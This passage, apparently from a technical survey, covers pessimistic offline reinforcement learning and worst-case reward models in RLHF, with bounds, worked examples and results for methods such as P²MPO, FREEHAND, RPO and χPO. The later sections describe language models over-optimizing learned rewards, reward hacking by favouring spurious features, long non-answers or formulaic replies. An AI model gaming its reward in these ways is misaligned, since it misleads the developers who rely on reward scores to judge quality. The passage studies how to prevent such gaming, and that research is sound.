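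SOReL's value estimates were also closer to the truth than those of fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that estimates a policy's return by bootstrapping from recorded data. SOReL's average error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation. The HalfCheetah figures leave out the small datasets where $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ didn't match. Leaving them out is a fair way to test SOReL, because the designer can see the mismatch offline, but SOReL gave no trustworthy estimate for those datasets.

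A second algorithm, TOReL, uses the same predicted returns to choose settings for existing methods, including MOPO and MOReL. The predictions had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. A tuning method with access to the true environment needed 5,000 to 36,000 interactions to match TOReL's choice on four tasks, and it didn't match it on Walker2D within the budget.

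These are good results for a method that never interacts with the environment, but the median return used to choose the penalty weight contains no penalty. A policy trained with a small $\lambda$ comes closer to maximizing that return directly, so where all the models share an error, the rule would seem to favour the settings that exploit it. The rule should be better at catching the untrained critic values that Sims and colleagues described, because it sums predicted rewards over complete rollouts without relying on a critic.

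Another option is to choose a target for which the size matters less, such as ARMOR's worst-case improvement over a reference policy.

### When no candidate model is right

Choosing a better size can't fully solve the problem if the model class doesn't contain the true environment. As the dataset grows, a set that shrinks like $1/n$ converges to the best-fitting wrong model, so the agent becomes increasingly confident in that model.

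The lower bound can still hold if, for each policy, the set contains a model whose return is no higher than the true return, even if that model is wrong about everything else. A wider set is more likely to contain such a model, which is a reason to keep the set above some minimum size. But widening the set does not always help. If a robot either clears a step or falls, and every candidate model predicts the average of the two outcomes, no choice of $\xi$ will make the agent plan for a fall.

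A short calculation shows how expensive such errors can be. Let $\bar{M}$ be any model in the set. The worst-case return of the learned policy is at most its return under $\bar{M}$, so the extra term in the loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\hat{\pi}}}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\bar{M}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P^*(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

If the best available model is off by a total variation of 0.001 everywhere, the misspecification term comes to 10 points at $\gamma = 0.99$, out of a largest possible return of 100. This is a worst case, since most small errors don't push the agent towards the worst states at every step. But more data won't reduce the term, and its size depends on which states the learned policy visits.

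Published bounds have a similar form. Fellows and colleagues write this form as $C/\sqrt{n} + m$, where $m$ is the part that more data can't remove, and they note that neither $C$ nor $m$ is known in practice. They extend their analysis to misspecified models and report a tighter bound than MOReL's for discount factors close to 1.

Their diagnostic may help here too. If $\mathcal{E}$ stays high as the dataset grows while $\mathcal{V}$ keeps falling, the problem is probably the model class or the ensemble. In their HalfCheetah tests, however, the warnings appeared on small datasets and disappeared with more data, so they don't show how well the diagnostic detects a wrong model class.

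### When the environment changes

The true environment can also change after the data are collected and so leave the set. For example, a robot's joints wear out, or a hospital starts to treat a different group of patients. The data-consistent set does not protect against this, because it is narrowest where the old environment is best known, and a change can affect those states as much as any others.

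In the running example, suppose that after deployment A's mean could fall by up to 0.02 and B's by up to 0.08. With only the uncertainty from limited data, the worst cases are 0.468 for A and 0.50 for B. Including the possible drops lowers them to 0.448 and 0.42, so the agent switches from B to A. With a hundred times as many records of each and the same averages, the combined worst cases become 0.477 for A and 0.51 for B, so the agent chooses B again. Even unlimited data wouldn't raise B's combined worst case above 0.52.

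A single large ignorance set used for both purposes would have the wrong shape. CPPO's adversary has the least freedom at common state-action pairs, so covering a moderate change at one of them would require a budget so large that the adversary could do anything at hundreds of others. ROMBRL did well under added noise with a single-radius set, but its data were fairly plentiful and the disturbance was the main threat.

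### Double pessimism

Blanchet and colleagues handle the two risks separately and take the worst case over both. Their method, P²MPO, first builds a data-consistent set $\mathcal{M}_D$ for the environment that produced the data. Around each model $P$ in it, there is a second set $\Phi(P)$ of changed environments, in which the prediction at every state and action may move by up to a distance $\rho$. The method then solves

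$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}_D}\, \min_{\tilde{P} \in \Phi(P)} J_{\tilde{P}}(\pi).$$

The data determine the first set, up to the choice of $\xi$. The designer chooses $\rho$ by judgement, as in a traditional robust MDP.

The guarantee uses the same argument as CPPO's. If $\mathcal{M}_D$ contains the environment that produced the data, the double minimum is at most the policy's worst return over all allowed changes to that environment. For sets based on total variation, the learned policy's worst return falls short of the best achievable one by at most

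$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{rob}}\; c_1' \ln(c_2' H N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c_1'$ and $c_2'$ are again unspecified constants. The shortfall shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. It is a shortfall in worst-case return, so the policy may do noticeably worse than an ordinary one if the environment never changes.

The coverage coefficient $C_{\text{rob}}$ is where the difficulty lies. It compares the data with the states and actions that the best robust policy would visit in every changed environment:

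$$C_{\text{rob}} = \max_{h}\, \sup_{P \in \Phi(P^*)} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{D}_h}\left[\left(\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{P,h}(s,a)}{d^{D}_h(s,a)}\right)^2\right].$$

Data from the old environment must therefore cover situations that may arise only in the new one. This assumption is weaker than covering every policy, and Blanchet and colleagues call it mild, but it can still be very hard to satisfy. With total variation, the adversary can move a share $\rho$ of the probability to any state. If $\rho = 0.1$ and the robust policy's action in some state makes up 0.01% of the records for a step after the first, the coefficient is at least $0.1^2/0.0001 = 100$. With continuous states, the adversary can concentrate that share on an arbitrarily small region, so the coefficient is infinite unless the designer restricts the changes further.

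Sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence rule out next states that were impossible in the old environment, which makes coverage easier when there are finitely many states. But they can also rule out the changes that matter. If the old environment was deterministic, they allow no change. The bound for these sets grows exponentially with the number of steps and increases as $\rho$ shrinks. The dependence on $\rho$ must come from the proof method, since at $\rho = 0$ the problem is the ordinary one that CPPO addresses.

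P²MPO is at least as hard to compute exactly as CPPO, because CPPO is a special case of it. P²MPO's main contribution is to separate the uncertainty that more data can reduce from the uncertainty that would remain.

### Treating ignorance and randomness together

A planner that allows for both ignorance and change may still ignore bad luck. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that worst-case planning normally uses the expected return under each model, so it is neutral towards randomness in the environment. This makes sense for a policy that will run many times, because good and bad runs average out.

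The distinction matters less for a decision made only once. Suppose action D gives a reward of 100 or 20 depending on a coin flip each time, while action E always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 100 or 20. A worst-case planner values D at 60 and E at 20. A planner that uses only the worse half of possible outcomes values both at 20. If the agent acts once, the two actions are the same gamble, so valuing them equally makes sense. Over 100 decisions, D's average reward will almost certainly be between 50 and 70, while E's will still be either 100 or 20.

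One chapter of Rigter's thesis, *One Risk to Rule Them All*, applies a risk-sensitive objective to offline learning to keep the policy away from regions where data are sparse. Unlike a worst-case objective, it accounts for how likely each outcome is, and the designer chooses how strongly to avoid bad outcomes.

Combining the two sources of uncertainty also avoids having to separate them, which ensembles do only roughly. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the ensemble's standard deviation, which combines both, tracked the model's errors about as well as or better than the other estimates. But the tests used deterministic simulators, where any randomness a model predicts is a sign of error. The result may not carry over to environments with real randomness.

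### Adding robustness after training

All of these methods fix the size of the set before training, so correcting a bad choice means retraining. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) leave the trained policy unchanged and add the adversary when the agent acts. Before each real action, the agent simulates several action sequences in its learned model. After every simulated step, a few gradient updates move the predicted next state towards states with lower value, within a chosen radius. The agent then favours the actions that do best under these worsened predictions.

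They tested this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, and on Hopper, after changing physical properties such as damping, friction and the mass of the torso. The method reduced the performance loss in every test. On Hopper, most of the benefit came from worsening the predictions, while on Reacher, planning ahead with the ordinary model already helped considerably.

The radius still has to be about right. With a changed torso mass on Hopper, settings of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 all worked well, but performance declined at 0.12. Changing the radius requires no retraining, so an operator could start with a small one and increase it as the robot wears out. However, the method needs more computation for each real action and has no formal guarantee over several steps. The adversary lowers the value a state would have in the unchanged environment, which can differ from its value after the change.

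Protecting an agent against changes in its environment also turned out to depend on protecting it against model errors where data is scarce. Herremans and colleagues stop each simulated rollout where the ensemble disagrees too much, as MOReL does. Without this cutoff, their method did worse on Reacher than the original policy. These agents had learned by interacting with their environment before the changes, so their models had been trained on the kinds of states that their policies visit. An agent trained only on a fixed dataset would probably depend on the cutoff even more.

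## Worst-case reward models learned from human preferences

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the uncertain model is usually a reward function instead of a dynamics model. They fit the reward function to a fixed set of comparisons between responses, and the language model may then learn to produce responses that the fitted reward overrates. Planning for the worst reward that fits the comparisons gives much the same guarantee as planning for the worst dynamics model, and researchers have turned the idea into loss functions that need little enough compute to be used for training language models. In their tests, pessimism prevented most of the damage from overly aggressive training but made little difference at ordinary settings. It does not protect against a bias in the comparisons, because the rewards that fit them tend to have the same bias.

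### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats a language model as a policy. The prompt $x$ is the state, and the whole response $a$ is the action. In the simplest version the episode ends after one response, so there are no transitions to learn. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in reward into the probability of each choice:

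$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If $a$'s reward is higher by 1, people prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The fitting method is again maximum likelihood, and the data-consistent set $\mathcal{R}_D$ is defined as in CPPO's likelihood version, with human choices in place of next states.

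### Over-optimization

Over-optimization happens when training keeps raising the learned reward while the true quality of the responses falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with a stronger "gold-standard" reward model and found that optimizing an imperfect reward can eventually lower the gold-standard score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two rewards grows predictably with the strength of optimization. The survey adds that methods without a separate reward model have the same problem, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data.

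A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward that looks informative can cause this. A language model gives three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the other two, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. RLHF multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its learned reward, and rescales, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization.

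| $\beta$ | Probability of the rare response | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization helps because the learned reward ranks the two common responses correctly. Strong optimization moves most of the probability to a response that the starting model almost never gave.

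### Why the worst case needs a reference policy

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the choice probabilities, so the comparisons can't rule out any constant. If nothing else limited the constant, the adversary could make every policy's worst-case return arbitrarily low, and the maximin rule couldn't rank policies at all. The solution is to subtract the return of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the same reward:

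$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_D} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; a' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big].$$

The constant cancels. The result resembles the worst-case improvement that ARMOR maximizes, but measuring improvement is a design choice in ARMOR, while here improvement is the only thing that can be estimated from the preference data.

The choice of reference can change which option the agent picks. Suppose people preferred B to A in 60 of 100 comparisons and C to A in 3 of 4. The estimated reward differences from A are 0.41 for B and 1.10 for C. With one standard error on either side, the intervals are [0.20, 0.61] for B and [−0.06, 2.25] for C. If the reference is A, the worst-case differences are 0 for A, 0.20 for B and −0.06 for C, so the agent picks B. If the reference is C, they are −2.25 for A, −2.05 for B and 0 for C, so the agent picks C.

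### When the plain estimate fails

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are linear in known features, $r(x,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(x,a)$. It proves that the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\theta$ becomes accurate along the feature differences that people have compared often. But a policy that maximizes the estimated reward can do badly, however many comparisons there are.

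The paper's example has four responses to a single prompt. Their features and true rewards are below, leaving out a third feature that is zero for all four.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between $a_2$ and $a_3$, is the only evidence about the first feature. The annotator has a 27% chance of preferring $a_2$, even though $a_3$ is better. If that happens, the estimate gives the first feature a positive weight, and the agent will usually pick $a_1$ or $a_2$, losing at least 1. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 for every $n$.

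The pessimistic version takes the worst case over an ellipsoid of weights around the estimate $\hat{\theta}$. As in linear MDPs, this amounts to subtracting a penalty:

$$\hat{\theta}^{\top}(\phi_{\pi} - v) - c\,\sqrt{(\phi_{\pi} - v)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi_{\pi} - v)}.$$

Here $\phi_{\pi}$ is the policy's average feature vector, $v$ is a reference vector, $\Sigma$ summarizes the feature differences in the recorded comparisons, and $c$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the example, the penalty on $a_1$ and $a_2$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, because only one comparison involves the first feature. But the penalty on $a_4$ shrinks, so the agent's loss falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ even though no comparison includes $a_4$.

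Zhu and colleagues also proved that this rate is the best possible, up to a constant, for problems where the comparisons cover the best response well. The earlier optimality results favoured pessimism under the same kind of assumption. For nonlinear reward models, including neural networks, their error bound has a term that doesn't vanish with more data.

### Planning against the worst reward in a set

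Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the restriction to linear rewards and allowed people to compare whole trajectories. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, builds the set $\mathcal{R}_D$ and solves the maximin problem above. The proof follows the same pattern as CPPO's, and the loss against any comparator $\pi_c$ is at most

$$\kappa\, C_r \sqrt{\frac{c \ln(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}},$$

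where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class and $c$ is now an unspecified constant. The coefficient $C_r$ is large if a reward function can be accurate on the recorded pairs and still misjudge the difference between the comparator and the reference policy. If the comparator is the reference policy, $C_r$ is 0, so the learned policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the behaviour that produced the recorded trajectories.

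The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little information a comparison provides when one option is far better than the other, since people nearly always make the same choice. For rewards between 0 and 5, $\kappa$ is about 150 under the Bradley–Terry model. The amount of data required grows with $\kappa^2$, which is about 22,600 in this case, so this bound is also too loose for planning a real dataset.

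If the transitions are also unknown, FREEHAND takes the worst case over rewards and transition models together, and the bound includes a second term for the transition error. Because people compare whole trajectories and judge only the total reward, the data must cover the comparator's complete trajectories. If the concentrability coefficient is 2 at every step, the coefficient for a 20-step trajectory can be as large as 2^20, or about a million. Zhan and colleagues proved that covering each step separately is not enough, since on some problems every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount however many comparisons it gets.

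### From an adversarial reward to an imitation term

FREEHAND's maximin step is computationally hard in general. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that reduces to one extra term in an ordinary training loss. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The derivation has four steps, in which $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices.

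1. They replace the limit on the set with a price, much as RAMBO does, and penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r}\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a) - r(x,a') - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\big] + \mathcal{L}_D(r).$$

2. They swap the maximum and the minimum, which leaves the solution unchanged if the reward class meets certain conditions. The inner problem is now to find the best policy for a known reward.

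3. That problem has an exact solution, $\pi_r(a \mid x) = \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta} / Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of the inner problem, before subtracting the reference policy's reward, is the average of $\beta \ln Z_r(x)$.

4. They turn the solution around and write the reward in terms of the policy, $r(x,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_r(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z_r(x)$. When they substitute this for the reference policy's reward, the two $Z_r$ terms cancel.

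Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ln \pi(a' \mid x)\big].$$

The last term is the usual loss for imitating examples. The adversary lowers the reward of the policy's responses relative to the reference responses. Rewards here correspond to log-probabilities, so this has the same effect as making the reference responses more likely. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the reference.

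An example with three responses, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, shows the difference from DPO. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has probability 0, however the probability is divided between the first and the third. The worthless third response can therefore get half the probability without raising the loss. The imitation term moves all the probability to the first response.

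Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% of the time in one series and 54% in the other, but with 150 prompts per series, both results could be due to chance. RPO also scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, with 7.38 against DPO's 7.28 in the first series and 7.92 against 7.69 in the second. DPO made the preferred responses in the dataset much less likely during training, and RPO reduced this effect. The extra term was designed to do this, so the reduction isn't independent evidence of better responses.

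The theory depends on the swap in step 2, which is valid if, for example, the reward class is convex. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of condition unrealistic for language models and proves that without it, adding an imitation term to DPO does not guarantee good performance under partial coverage.

### Why the usual penalty is too weak

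RLHF and DPO already penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Huang and colleagues argue that this penalty grows too slowly to work as pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. They add a penalty on the $\chi^2$-divergence, which limits the factor to about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to a response that has probability 1 in 10,000 under the starting model, and 0 to everything else. The KL penalty alone lets that response's probability rise to 69%, while the combined penalty keeps it below 0.1%.

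The $\chi^2$-divergence is closely related to coverage. Define an average version of the concentrability coefficient as $C_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)]$, which equals 1 plus twice the $\chi^2$-divergence. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error in reward differences on responses from the starting model, the average error on the policy's responses is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi}}$. For every value of $C_{\pi}$,

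$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi}} - \beta\, C_{\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The penalty limits how much the agent can overrate any policy, even one that the data barely cover. A KL penalty can't do this because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the possible error grows with the square root of that ratio.

The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\ln z$ in DPO's loss with $z + \ln z$, where $z = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$. Like CPPO's guarantee, χPO's depends only on how well the data cover the comparator. However, the best $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coefficient, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from the data.

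An example shows how χPO differs from using only a KL penalty. The starting model gives a safe response worth 0.5 half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where one is worth 1 and the other 0. All other responses are worth 0. With $n = 1{,}000$ comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then confuse the two. If it does, at $\beta = 0.032$ the policy with only a KL penalty gives the worthless rare response more than 99.9% of the time, while χPO's policy gives it less than 1% of the time.

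A larger KL penalty would also work in this example. At $\beta = 0.145$, the worthless response gets only 3% of the probability, and the loss against the safe response is about 0.03. Huang and colleagues give a more complicated example in which no value of $\beta$ is good enough for DPO.

They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to a baseline.

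| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO perform about equally at the standard setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, which is also the best setting for both. A badly chosen setting does much less harm to χPO. It still over-optimizes to some extent, and its win rate at $\beta = 0.05$ fell by 8.5 points after four passes. The comparison also favours χPO somewhat, because the same $\beta$ gives it a stronger penalty. A developer who can test the finished model and tune DPO carefully would gain little from χPO, but one who has to choose the settings in advance could gain a lot.

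The guarantee assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, which rules out cycles where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues judge a policy by how well it does against every alternative. They construct two problems that no algorithm can distinguish using the data, even though the data cover a best policy in each. Every algorithm therefore falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8 on one of the two, however many comparisons it has.

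### Reward ensembles

An older and simpler approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this for summarization and for a dialogue assistant in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each five times to produce 25 reward models per task. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But given 16 responses to choose from, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Training a policy on one of the reward models increased the disagreement.

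Ensembles of five reduced over-optimization compared with single reward models. They worked better when the members came from different pretraining runs, because members that shared a run tended to overrate the same responses. Taking the lowest of the five scores, the most literal worst case, did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus a standard deviation. The undetermined constant is also a problem here, since a minimum over models with different constants is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training every model so that its rewards for the two responses in each pair summed to nearly zero.

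Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived several of these rules from a single formula,

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the plausible rewards for a response. This is the soft worst case that appeared earlier for transition models. If five models give scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the formula gives 2.90 at $\beta = 10$ and 2.16 at $\beta = 1$. It approaches the mean of 3 for very large $\beta$ and the minimum of 1 for very small $\beta$. Cutting the formula off after its second term gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, another common rule.

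Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles require. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions whose members share most of their network and versions that average the weights of several models into one. Another option is to penalize unfamiliar responses directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. The method builds on random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate another with random weights and treats a large imitation error as a sign of unfamiliar input. The paper proves that subtracting such a penalty improves on ordinary best-of-N sampling in a simplified setting, which it presents as an aid to intuition rather than a realistic model of language.

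### Errors that all plausible rewards share

All of these methods rely on disagreement among plausible rewards or on distance from the data, and neither helps when every reward that fits the comparisons has the same error. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, every member of an ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. The lowest score is still positive, and so is every value of the formula above. Policies trained on ensembles also wrote summaries that were too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured summary quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers.

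*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as decision-making under a misspecified model. The guarantees for preference data require realizability and assume that people's choices follow the true reward. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the reward function that best explains their choices gives longer answers higher reward. More data of the same kind only makes the agent more confident in this error, as it does when the class of dynamics models is wrong.

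Pessimism can also make such an error harder to notice. RPO's imitation term keeps the policy close to responses that people preferred, so, as with the survival instinct, the policy may behave well even if it learned little from the comparisons. Huang and colleagues note that collecting new comparisons during training reduces over-optimization, because people then judge the responses that the policy has started to favour. The new comparisons fill gaps in coverage, but they would repeat the bias if the annotators had the same preference for length.
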